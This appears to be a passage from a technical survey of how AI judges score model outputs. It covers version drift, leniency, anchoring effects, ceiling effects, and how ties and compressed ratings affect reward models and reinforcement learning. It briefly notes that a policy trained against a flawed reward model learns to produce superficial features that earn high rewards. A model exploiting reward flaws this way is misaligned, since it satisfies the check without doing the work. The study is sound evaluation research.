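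Zhang and Yang propose a check that uses about 200 judge calls before a new version of the judge goes into use. First, if more than half the anchors get the same score, the developer shouldn't use the new version. Next, if the order of the anchors has changed more than it does when one version scores them twice, the developer should rescore everything or keep the old version. An offset or another simple mapping is appropriate only if the scale alone has changed.

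They set these thresholds after seeing most of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations harsher than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 harsher on a larger set. Recalibrating, as the check indicated, reduced from 33% to 19% the share of proposals that the two versions put on different sides of a cutoff. DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one, but they didn't test whether recalibration helped with that pair.

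### Severity in judgements of hate speech and summaries

Rasch models, which estimate a rater's severity together with the quality of what they rate, show that a single severity figure has similar limits. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine judges on a scale built from human ratings of hateful comments. A higher score means a more hateful comment, so a rater who is lenient in the technical sense readily rates comments as hateful. All nine judges were more lenient in this sense than the median human rater. Llama 3.3 was the most lenient, with about three times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent ratings. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be closer to human raters.

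The judges applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but they were mostly more reluctant than it predicted to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for genocide. About 75% of human raters said that one comment about violence against disabled people called for mass killing, compared with 11% of the judges. Correcting each judge with a single offset for all questions would increase the errors on questions like these.

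Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine judges significantly less likely to rate content as hateful. On the question about violence, the judges agreed well even though the steps of their rating scale were out of order, so agreement alone was not enough to establish that the scale worked.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* examines what remains after a Rasch model has accounted for severity. It covers 17 small open-weight judges and eight human raters of 1,600 news summaries. The two groups' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when only the larger judges and the expert raters were compared. The study also measured how far the scores for each summary and criterion differed from the Rasch model's predictions. These differences correlated at only about 0.09 between judges and people in both comparisons. Judges had more trouble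 with factual consistency, while people had more trouble with coherence. After severity is corrected, judges and people therefore still make errors on different outputs, so developers can't use disagreement among people to predict where a judge will be unreliable.

### When the judge stays the same but the outputs improve

A judge can also become less accurate even if it doesn't change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used answers from older, weaker models to train three models to pick the correct answer from a pair, then tested these judges on answers from newer, stronger models. On difficult maths problems, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points across all nine combinations of model and training method.

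Part of this fall could be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. To separate this from the effect of outdated training data, Singh and colleagues trained new judges on the stronger models' answers and tested them on the same pairs. The new judges were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate than the old ones, so outdated training data accounted for part of the problem. On the weaker models' answers, the new judges ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better. Continuing to train an old judge on newer answers also helped, and for two of the three models it worked about as well as training a new one.

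Most judges were also less accurate, by up to 10 points, on questions that hadn't appeared in their training. Singh and colleagues studied choices between a right and a wrong answer, so their results show a loss of accuracy, not a change in severity.

*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for this kind of loss, in which a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases have changed. Re-scoring old anchors wouldn't reveal it, since an unchanged judge would give them much the same scores. The developer needs fresh human judgements of recent outputs. *PromptOps* uses such judgements to revise the judge's prompt, which recovered accuracy in its experiments, although the best time to revise depended on the judge and the cost.

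### What carries over to preference data

Version changes also shift scores on preference data, though there is only one measured example. *Who Drifted* compares two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on about 1,500 HelpSteer2 answers. The newer model scored four of the five attributes higher, by 2% to 7% of the scale, while correctness hardly changed. On essays, the changes ranged from 2% to 13%. The average helpfulness score rose by about a quarter of a point on the 0-to-4 scale, but the two models gave the same score to only 64% of the answers. Subtracting a constant from the newer model's scores would correct the average but not most of the individual differences.

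The essay judges' harshness may partly carry over to preference data, since most judges in the random-number study favoured a 3 for HelpSteer2 answers where people favoured a 4. But those judges were small models, and the hate speech results show that whether judges are harsher or more lenient than people depends heavily on the task. Developers should therefore measure severity on their own data.

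Even a constant shift does harm when a dataset mixes scores from different versions of a judge. On a ten-point scale, the shift between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 would be 1.3 points, enough to rank an answer above one that is a full point better.

Pairwise comparison avoids that problem, but updating a pairwise judge doesn't always improve it. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, which used mostly pairwise data, enlarging a Qwen judge from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised its accuracy on one difficult test from 46% to 62%. But no new MiniMax release produced a reliable gain over the previous one, and the latest still changed its choice in 14.7% of cases when the two answers swapped places.

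Anchors can also be used to monitor model judges, but 20 may be too few when a change is unannounced. *Who Drifted* simulated a monitor that re-scored one of 200 anchors after every five new outputs. It detected the Gemini change in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2, after a median of 498 outputs, or about 100 anchor scores. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. The test also has to account for repeated checking, because an ordinary significance test repeated after every new anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

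The choice of anchors matters more for preference data than for essays, because so many answers score near the top. Some anchors should be mediocre, like some of the outputs that annotators share, so that a more lenient judge has room to score them higher. The developer also needs some anchors from recent models, because a judge whose severity changes differently on weak and strong work, as Gemma's did, may look stable on anchors from older models.

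## Reference answers and example scores as anchors

Recalibration uses anchor items to correct scores after a judge has given them. Developers can also show anchors to a rater during scoring: a description of each score level, a correct answer, or an example with its score. A good anchor can make a rater use more of the scale. Showing 30 scored clock drawings to GPT-5, for instance, more than doubled the share of top drawings that it scored correctly. But a rater can rely too heavily on an anchor, so that the score depends on the anchor as well as the output.

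### Behaviourally anchored scales

Psychologists first tried using examples as anchors with human raters. In *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963), Smith and Kendall proposed rating scales that mark each level with an example of behaviour instead of a word such as "good" or "average". People who know the job choose the qualities to rate and write examples of good, middling and poor work for each. A second group then matches each example to the quality it illustrates, without knowing which one the writer had in mind, and the designers drop any example that the group can't place consistently. Finally, judges rate the behaviour in each remaining example. If they broadly agree, their average rating sets the example's position on the scale.

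A scale for rating the clarity of answers about heat pumps might include the example "explains what a refrigerant is before describing what it does". If four people rate this example 6, 7, 7 and 8, it can mark level 7. An example that they rate 2, 5, 8 and 9 averages 6 but would be a poor marker for level 6, because they disagree about it.

The method takes a lot of work. Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis reviewed the trials in *Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (1975) and found that it didn't consistently reduce leniency compared with simpler scales. Clearer levels can't help with managers who notice poor work but don't report it. They might help annotators more, but these trials can't show that.

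The description of the top score also sets the ceiling, as it did for the news summaries that annotators scored from 1 to 7. Agreement between raters won't reveal such a ceiling, because they can agree closely whether or not the rubric separates good answers from excellent ones. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges using the same rubric differed by only 0.021 on average within a model family and 0.039 across families, on scores that averaged about 0.87.

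### What a correct answer adds

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested how well four small open-weight judges recognise right and wrong answers. The judges used a 1-to-5 scale to score one correct and one wrong answer to each of 1,500 benchmark questions, with and without the correct answer in the prompt.

| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
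|---|---|---|
| Average score of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average score of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Correct answers that scored 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

The reference answer more than doubled the score gap between right and wrong answers, but it also moved the correct ones close to the ceiling. Since the judges gave whole-number scores, an average of 4.90 means at least about 90% of the correct answers received a 5.

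A reference answer therefore helps a judge detect errors more than it helps them rank good answers. A judge who has a correct heat-pump explanation to compare against should find it easier to mark down the muddled answer. But the dense answer and the clear one both agree with the reference, so both may get a 5. That is likely in this experiment because its instructions defined a 5 as fully consistent with the reference.

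The improvement probably wouldn't be the same size on ordinary outputs. The correct answer the judges scored appears to have been identical to the reference, so they could recognise it by matching the words. The instructions also changed from rating truthfulness to rating consistency with the reference, so the reference may not account for the whole improvement.

References seem to help with open-ended answers too, though less. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) used two datasets in which people had scored answers from 1 to 5. Without a reference, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.57 on one dataset and 0.55 on the other. With a reference answer labelled as a 5, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.63. The higher figures also come from a majority vote over three scores, which may explain part of the gain.

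### When the reference has a score attached

When Li and colleagues added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant, the scores of unrelated answers unexpectedly shifted. They began their study after this result.

One study tested how a reference answer's score affects judges, using references at every level from 1 to 5. The datasets already had references worth 5, so one model wrote others to fit the descriptions of scores 1 to 4, and another checked them. Five judges then scored the same outputs with each kind of reference. When the reference was labelled 1 to 4, the judges tended to give scores close to that label, most noticeably DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models. A reference labelled 3 can therefore compress the scale by drawing the scores of both good and bad outputs towards the middle.

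Reference answers labelled 5 gave the best or nearly the best agreement with people and didn't pull scores towards the label in the same way. They still changed 35% to 49% of scores, depending on the judge and dataset, but a useful reference should change some scores.

The references with low scores were also worse answers, so the experiment can't show whether the score or the text caused the pull. Attaching different scores to the same reference would separate the two effects. Until someone does that, showing a full-mark reference is the safer choice.

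The balance of good and bad verdicts in a set of examples can also affect how lenient a judge is. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied this balance for a judge grading answers to questions about videos. Examples that were mostly acceptances made the judge more lenient, but an equally strong skew towards rejections did not make it harsher. A developer who replaces the examples in a judge's prompt may therefore see measured accuracy rise even though the answers being graded have not changed.

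### A visible earlier score

Irrelevant numbers can sway people's estimates, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Participants estimated 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

Model judges often see earlier scores because many systems have a model revise its work until a judge accepts it, and the record of each attempt stays in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. Without telling the judges that it was random, the researchers had picked that score from below 4, the mark needed for acceptance,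 so it contained no information about the text.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower average scores with the added details than without them. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

An earlier score in the prompt can lower a judge's new score, but a lower earlier score doesn't always lower it more. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave the text an average of 5.00 with no added details, 4.80 when the prompt only called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. The probability that its score began with a 4 rose from 7% to nearly 100%, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If the judge had simply blended the earlier score with its own view, 1.0 would have had a larger effect than 3.9. On a summarisation task, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the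 new one by about 0.27. The judge may be reacting partly to the number and partly to the sign that someone has already rejected the work. The experiment can't fully separate these reactions because the attempt number appeared only alongside the earlier score.

Telling the judge to ignore the details didn't solve the problem. On the same summarisation task, GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 when it had to analyse the text step by step. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories. A wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68% with the ordinary prompt, but only to 74% with the warning.

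Anchors can also sway judges that can check the facts for themselves. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges both confirmed that all 200 rows of a database transfer had arrived. One had also seen a false warning from an earlier check, deferred to it, and gave the work 0.70. The other gave it 0.99.

Other models' answers can have a similar influence, but the direction varies by judge. When Guerra and colleagues showed judges six answers supposedly given by other people, Mistral rated the same answer higher if all six were right and lower if all six were wrong. Gemma, Llama and two GPT models did the opposite, perhaps because an answer looks better next to bad ones.

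The safest remedy is to leave earlier scores out of the judge's prompt, including the trusted scores of anchor items when a developer has the judge re-score them to look for drift.

### Reversing the scale

The numbers on a scale can themselves influence a judge. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the scale, so that "excellent" was a 1 instead of a 5, and leaving the descriptions unchanged. They converted each reversed score $s^r$ back to the usual direction:

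$$\tilde{s} = 6 - s^r$$

A judge that follows the descriptions will give an excellent answer a 5 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed scale, and the 1 converts to a 5. A judge that follows only the numbers will give it a 5 both times, and the second 5 converts to a 1.

Judges don't always repeat their own scores even when the scale stays the same, so Kim and colleagues also ran the normal version twice. They measured the effect of reversal as

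$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of scores that matched between the two normal runs, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that matched between a normal run and the converted reversed run.

On news summaries, the repeat run showed that reversal affected Gemma 4's scores much more than GPT-5.4's, even though the two judges' scores matched after reversal at similar rates. Gemma's scores matched 98% of the time on the repeat run and 81% after reversal, a drop of 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4's match rate fell only 4 points, from 86% to 82%.

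Both judges mainly followed the descriptions. If they had followed only the numbers, their scores would have matched only when they gave a 3. But the numbers still had some influence. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal reduced agreement in 34 of 35 combinations, and by more than 2 percentage points in 30. This measure doesn't show whether scores became more lenient or more severe, and some of the disagreement may come from confusion over an unusual scale.

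On the summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected when they rated factual consistency, which they could check against the original article, and most affected when they rated coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they have something definite to check, but safety ratings on another benchmark didn't fit this pattern.

Averaging the normal and converted scores improved agreement with individual human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually by 0.01 to 0.02 on a rank correlation. But it doubles the cost, and part of the improvement may come from the half points that averaging creates, which break ties.

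### How a ceiling can create false evidence of bias

All of these experiments change the prompt and look for a change in the score. A maximum score can distort that comparison. Suppose a judge scores three answers from 1 to 10, and a note in the prompt either praises or criticises the author. Praise raises the judge's opinion by 2 points and criticism lowers it by 2.

| Score without a note | Score with praise | Score with criticism |
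|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Average change | +1 | −2 |

The judge is equally sensitive to both notes, but criticism seems to have twice the effect of praise because the 9 could rise by only one point and the 10 could not rise at all, while all three scores could fall. Similarly, a favourable check with no warnings could hardly have raised the database judge's score of 0.99.

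The table could support a second false finding. Praise adds 2 points to the weakest answer and nothing to the strongest. If the answers came from different models, a researcher might conclude that praise influences the judge only when it grades the weaker model's answers. *Systematic Measurement Error on Bounded Scales* explains that economists and psychologists have different names for this problem, including censored data and ceiling effects.

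*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) showed the same mechanism in simulated data. Its test for interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, should raise a false alarm in 5% of datasets that contain none. The simulated effects only added together, but the scores were then rounded and cut off at the ends of the scale. In 19 of 20 settings, the test found interactions in clearly more than 5% of the datasets. These interactions existed in the recorded scores but not in the scores before rounding.

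A ceiling doesn't explain every lopsided result. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that negative cues substantially lowered the scores that seven judges gave, while positive cues barely raised them. This pattern remained when stricter instructions lowered the average score from about 8.5, where a ceiling was a plausible explanation, to about 5.5, where scores had much more room to rise. A ceiling also can't explain why one-sided examples made the video judge more lenient but not harsher, because a ceiling would have hidden the increase in scores.

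To check whether a ceiling explained the effect of earlier scores, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text with a normal average between 3.0 and 4.5, where scores had room to rise. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points. The ceiling may have enlarged the effect in other combinations, but it can't fully explain it. Every earlier score was below 4, so the study doesn't show whether a high earlier score would raise new ones.

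Researchers can also correct for a ceiling statistically. A Tobit model treats a maximum score as "at least this much". If the judge's underlying opinion $s^*$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of recording the maximum $M$ is

$$P(s^* \ge M) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{M-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and praise raises the share of 10s from 16% to 50%. The model infers that the average opinion rose by a full point, from 9 to 10, although the average recorded score rose by only about 0.7.

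*The As-If Machine* (2026) used this method in a study of people's attitudes to policy risks and found no evidence that a ceiling had hidden the effects. The correction depends on the assumed shape of the distribution and applies to averages, not individual outputs.

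## What a reward model learns from ties and compressed ratings

The damage a ceiling effect does in training depends on how developers use the scores. Some reward models learn to predict the scores. Others learn from comparisons between pairs of outputs, which developers either collect directly or derive from scores. Most reward models of this second kind use the Bradley-Terry model.

### Why constant leniency cancels

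The Bradley-Terry model gives every output a reward $r$. The probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give A an even chance, a difference of 1 gives it 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $w$ is the winner of a pair and $l$ the loser.

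Suppose a rater with leniency $b$ values every output at $r + b$. If that rater judges both outputs, the leniency cancels:

$$(r_A + b) - (r_B + b) = r_A - r_B$$

If one rater scores A and another scores B, the difference between their standards remains:

$$(r_A + b_1) - (r_B + b_2) = r_A - r_B + (b_1 - b_2)$$

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model assumes that only the difference in rewards matters and that annotators have no effects of their own. The second assumption fails when a pair is built from different raters' scores. If A and B are equally good but A's rater is one unit more lenient, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 73%.

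When outputs are randomly assigned to raters, these errors favour each side equally often and mostly add noise. Changing the judge is more dangerous because, if the new version mainly scores a newer model's outputs, the shift in scores consistently helps or hurts that model. The reward model then learns to raise or lower the reward for whatever distinguishes the newer model's writing.

Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between two rewards, so the rewards have no fixed zero. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a model whose rewards on a standard test ran from −33.5 to 2.7. Such rewards can rank several answers to one prompt, but a developer who wants to keep every output above a fixed standard needs a model trained to predict scores.

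### Four outputs and a cap at 8

Suppose four answers have true quality 6, 8, 9 and 10, and the rater records anything above 8 as an 8. The recorded scores are 6, 8, 8 and 8.

A regression model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average score that each kind of output receives. Here that average is 8 for each of the three best answers, so the fitted reward rises with quality until it reaches 8 and then stays flat.

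Noise in the ratings slightly reduces the effect of the cap. If the rater's opinion varies around true quality with a standard deviation of 1, the four answers average about 5.99, 7.60, 7.92 and 7.99. The answers stay in the right order, but the two best differ by only 0.07 points, and a model would need a great many ratings to learn that difference.

The other route converts the scores into pairs and drops the ties.

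| True qualities | Recorded scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | 6 and 8 | 8 wins |
| 6 and 9 | 6 and 8 | 9 wins |
| 6 and 10 | 6 and 8 | 10 wins |
| 8 and 9 | 8 and 8 | Dropped |
| 8 and 10 | 8 and 8 | Dropped |
| 9 and 10 | 8 and 8 | Dropped |

Three of the six pairs remain, and the weakest answer loses in all three, so none of them compares two strong answers. In general, if $k$ of $n$ outputs reach the cap, $k(k-1)/2$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs are lost to ties, so no pairs are left once the model writes nothing below 8.

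Regression teaches the reward model that the three best answers are equal, whereas the pairs left after dropping ties contain no information about their order. With only those pairs, the rewards depend on whatever separated the winners from the loser. If the winners were longer, the longest of the three may get the highest reward, whether or not it is the best. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about reward models for generated video. Training only on wins and losses doesn't constrain rewards among the good videos, so a few with some superficial feature can get very high rewards, and a policy will learn to produce that feature.

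Developers often discard close pairs because the labels are unreliable. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites two examples. Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs in which one answer was "better" or "significantly better", and the developers of Qwen2 used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several answers.

Pairs derived from ratings can also be mislabeled. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked such pairs with an independent reward model, which gave the lower-rated response the higher reward in a noticeable number of cases. In the first HelpSteer dataset, the model gave the two responses in most pairs nearly equal rewards. Wang and colleagues report that converting ratings to pairs gave comparatively poor results in their early experiments.

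### Training on the ties

The simplest way to keep a tie is to treat it as half a win for each side. The loss for a tied pair with reward difference $d$ is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest when $d$ is 0, so training pulls the two rewards together. *EditReward* (2025), on image editing, instead turns a tied pair into two opposite preferences when each image is better in a different respect. For a model with one overall reward, this has the same effect as the half-and-half label.

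Two older statistical models make a tie an outcome in its own right. Rao and Kupper proposed theirs in 1967, reasoning that a judge can't perceive differences below some threshold $\alpha$. One output wins only if its advantage clears the threshold:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - \alpha)$$

The probability of a tie is what remains after subtracting both outputs' chances of winning from 1. Davidson's 1970 model makes this probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. This keeps the odds of A beating B, when there is a winner, the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. Both models in the table use settings that make equally good outputs tie half the time, as Chen and colleagues did.

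| Reward difference | Bradley-Terry: better output wins | Rao-Kupper: better output wins | Rao-Kupper: tie | Davidson: better output wins | Davidson: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 48% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 25% | 53% | 39% |

Many datasets don't give annotators the option of a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens if annotators who see no difference choose at random and developers fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With $\theta = e^{\alpha}$, the fitted difference is

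$$\Delta\hat{r} = \Delta r + \ln\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta r}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta r}}$$

At the table's setting, $\theta = 3$, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.77 and a difference of 2 becomes 1.61. This compresses the rewards but doesn't change their order. Dropping the ties instead stretches a difference of 1 to 1.47 if ties follow the Rao-Kupper model, and leaves it at 1 if they follow Davidson's.

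Chen and colleagues tested both tie models with Direct Preference Optimization, which treats an output's reward as how much more likely the policy has become to write it. For one translation task, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to training without a tie model made the translations worse. With either tie model, the translations were about as good as with clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to its starting point.

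Training without ties made the policy overconfident about close pairs. On new tied pairs, it gave one translation a probability of nearly 100% of being better. Using its reward differences to sort new pairs into clear and tied correctly identified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the tied ones. Training with ties under the Rao-Kupper model changed these figures to 75% and 72%.

Later evidence is mixed. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a video reward model with explicit ties, also reports that ordinary Bradley-Terry training often produces sizeable reward differences between tied videos. But in *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict how simple game environments change, counting ties as half-wins had only small, inconsistent effects. Those ties came from an exact error measure, not a human or model rater.

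None of these methods corrects for a ceiling effect, because they all treat a tie as evidence that two outputs are close in quality. In the example above, the answers of quality 8 and 10 tie, although they are as far apart as the answers of quality 6 and 8. Training on that tie pulls their rewards together, which is the same error the regression model makes. Tie models make sense when a rater has compared two outputs and found them equal, but not when the tie comes from capped scores.

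Lian and colleagues accept this drawback. They add pairs of videos that both passed a pass-or-fail check and label them as ties, so that the reward model stops singling out a few of them. They don't label pairs of failed videos as ties, because one failure may be much worse than the other. The same objection applies to pairs of passing videos, which may also differ widely in quality.

### How much better, not just which

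Developers can also train on strength labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta tried subtracting a margin $m$ from the reward difference:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives one set of margins that Meta tried, from 3 for the strongest preference to 0 for the weakest. Wang and colleagues instead proposed multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference, which works like including a strong preference several times in the training data.

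The methods differ in the size of the update. Suppose the winner's reward is already 2 higher than the loser's. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to this gap has a magnitude of 0.12, out of a maximum of 1. Adding a margin of 3 raises it to 0.73, because the gap is still smaller than the margin. Multiplying the ordinary loss by 3 instead raises it to 0.36.

Developers have to choose these numbers by hand, but Afsharrad and colleagues let the model learn the boundaries between strength levels, much as a Rasch model learns the thresholds between scores. They compared their best version with three older methods on three base models, two datasets and two tests, and it had the highest overall score in seven of the twelve comparisons. Learned boundaries also helped with miscalibrated labels. Moving between a quarter and all of the labels by one level left average accuracy on one test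 between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels.

The usefulness of preference-strength labels depends on their reliability. In *ResponseRank* (2025), using agreement between annotators as a measure of strength raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Using annotators' own reports of strength raised it by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

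A strength label computed from capped scores has the same ceiling as the scores. The answers of quality 6 and 10 differ by 4 points, but their recorded scores differ by 2. A label the annotator gives directly avoids this. Its own maximum affects pairs that are far apart in quality, whose order is rarely in doubt.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same outputs

Wang and colleagues compared regression and Bradley-Terry training on the same outputs. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call them equal, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences.

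When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, which means many tied scores left out a difference that people could see. These ties came from every level of the scale, so the figure doesn't show how often this happened with top scores.

Forcing annotators to choose didn't eliminate ties. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar preferences and rounded the result. This gave zero for 22% of pairs because annotators disagreed about the winner. The researchers left these pairs out of training, so the training data still lacked many of the closest contrasts.

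The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, both overall and in a category that includes comparisons of good answers with great ones.

| Training method | Overall | Harder chat comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Bradley-Terry scaled by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |

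Regression and the best Bradley-Terry version were about equally accurate, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Further adjusting the combined model's weights raised its overall score to 94.1 but didn't change its score on the harder comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether training uses all the information in it. This result may not hold for ratings with a severe ceiling, because HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores were fairly well spread. GPT-4 also supplied some of the correct answers in the harder category, which favours reward models trained on its judgements.

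Strength labels can shift, just as scores can. The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains over 40,000 comparisons with the same labels. For general, science and coding prompts, the averaged preferences had two peaks, one near "better" for each answer. For prompts in languages other than English, they had a single peak near zero, as in the 2024 data.

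The researchers suggest two explanations. The company that supplied annotators for the first three groups may have trained them to give stronger judgements than the annotators for the multilingual prompts, who came from another company. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, because they came from the same older collection as the 2024 prompts. Neither explanation is enough alone. The first company also supplied the 2024 annotators, whose preferences peaked near zero, and the coding prompts came from the older collection but still drew stronger judgements. Whatever the cause, "better" may not mean the same thing in each part of the data, and a loss scaled by preference strength gives more weight to annotators who use strong labels freely.

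### Does pairwise comparison cure a ceiling?

A direct comparison has no maximum score, so two excellent outputs can't tie by both reaching it. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much direct comparison reduces ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values when it scored answers separately from 0 to 100, and its scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it saw both answers together and could still call a tie, it did so on only 3.9%.

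The scores tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time, so the judge could detect many differences that its scores didn't record. Accuracy was 66.3% when the difference was small and 94.1% when it was large. The benefit of direct comparison also depended on the task. In a stricter test with four candidates per prompt and a limit on computation, comparing every pair did worse than scoring.

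Noisy choices between nearly equal outputs carry some information, but a developer needs many of them to detect a difference. If two outputs differ in reward by 0.2, the better one should win 55% of the time. After 400 independent comparisons, the observed share has a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, so a 5-point lead over chance would be barely detectable. A reward model can combine evidence from many similar pairs, but a dataset with one label per pair records each near-tie as a full win for one output.

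People find close comparisons hard too. Lian and colleagues had five annotators label the same videos with both pass-or-fail verdicts and comparisons. Agreement was 77.3% on the verdicts and 54.7% on the comparisons, and it was still lower on the comparisons after correcting for chance agreement.

The order of the answers also affects judges' verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the answers were swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small judges and found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% to 76.2% of cases, depending on the judge.

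Comparing two identical texts is the cleanest test, because any preference between them must be false. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, named such preferences after the signal that a light sensor produces in darkness. Four judges, each with two prompts, compared 102 answers with exact copies and picked a winner in only 2 of the 816 comparisons, both times with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Another judge picked no winner in 485 comparisons with either prompt. But when the texts were blank, Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in all 80 comparisons.

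The models had far more trouble recognizing ties between answers that differed in wording but not in quality. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of different answers that met the same requirements on a checklist, and showed each pair in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner every time, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did so 99.2% of the time, and the 32-billion version did so 25.8% of the time. Llama chose the same position in both orders for 58 of the 60 pairs, so its choices depended almost entirely on position. The smaller Qwen chose the same answer in both orders for 27 pairs, and some of those preferences may reflect real differences that the checklist didn't cover.

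A stricter prompt stopped the larger Qwen from picking winners among these equal answers. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the judge chose it only 50% of the time, down from 94%, because it called ties instead. On a task with a definite answer, three newer judges correctly called a tie on all 96 pairs of differently written programs that gave the same results.

A developer can remove position preferences by showing every pair in both orders and keeping only the verdicts that match. But many of the discarded pairs will be close, so the remaining data will again contain few comparisons between strong outputs. Treating a reversed verdict as a tie keeps the pair, but training then moves the two rewards closer together even if one output is slightly better.

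## What happens to reinforcement learning when most rewards are equal

Equal scores also cause trouble in reinforcement learning, because several popular methods learn only from differences between outputs to the same prompt. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of outputs and a rater scores them all. GRPO then gives each output an advantage,

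$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

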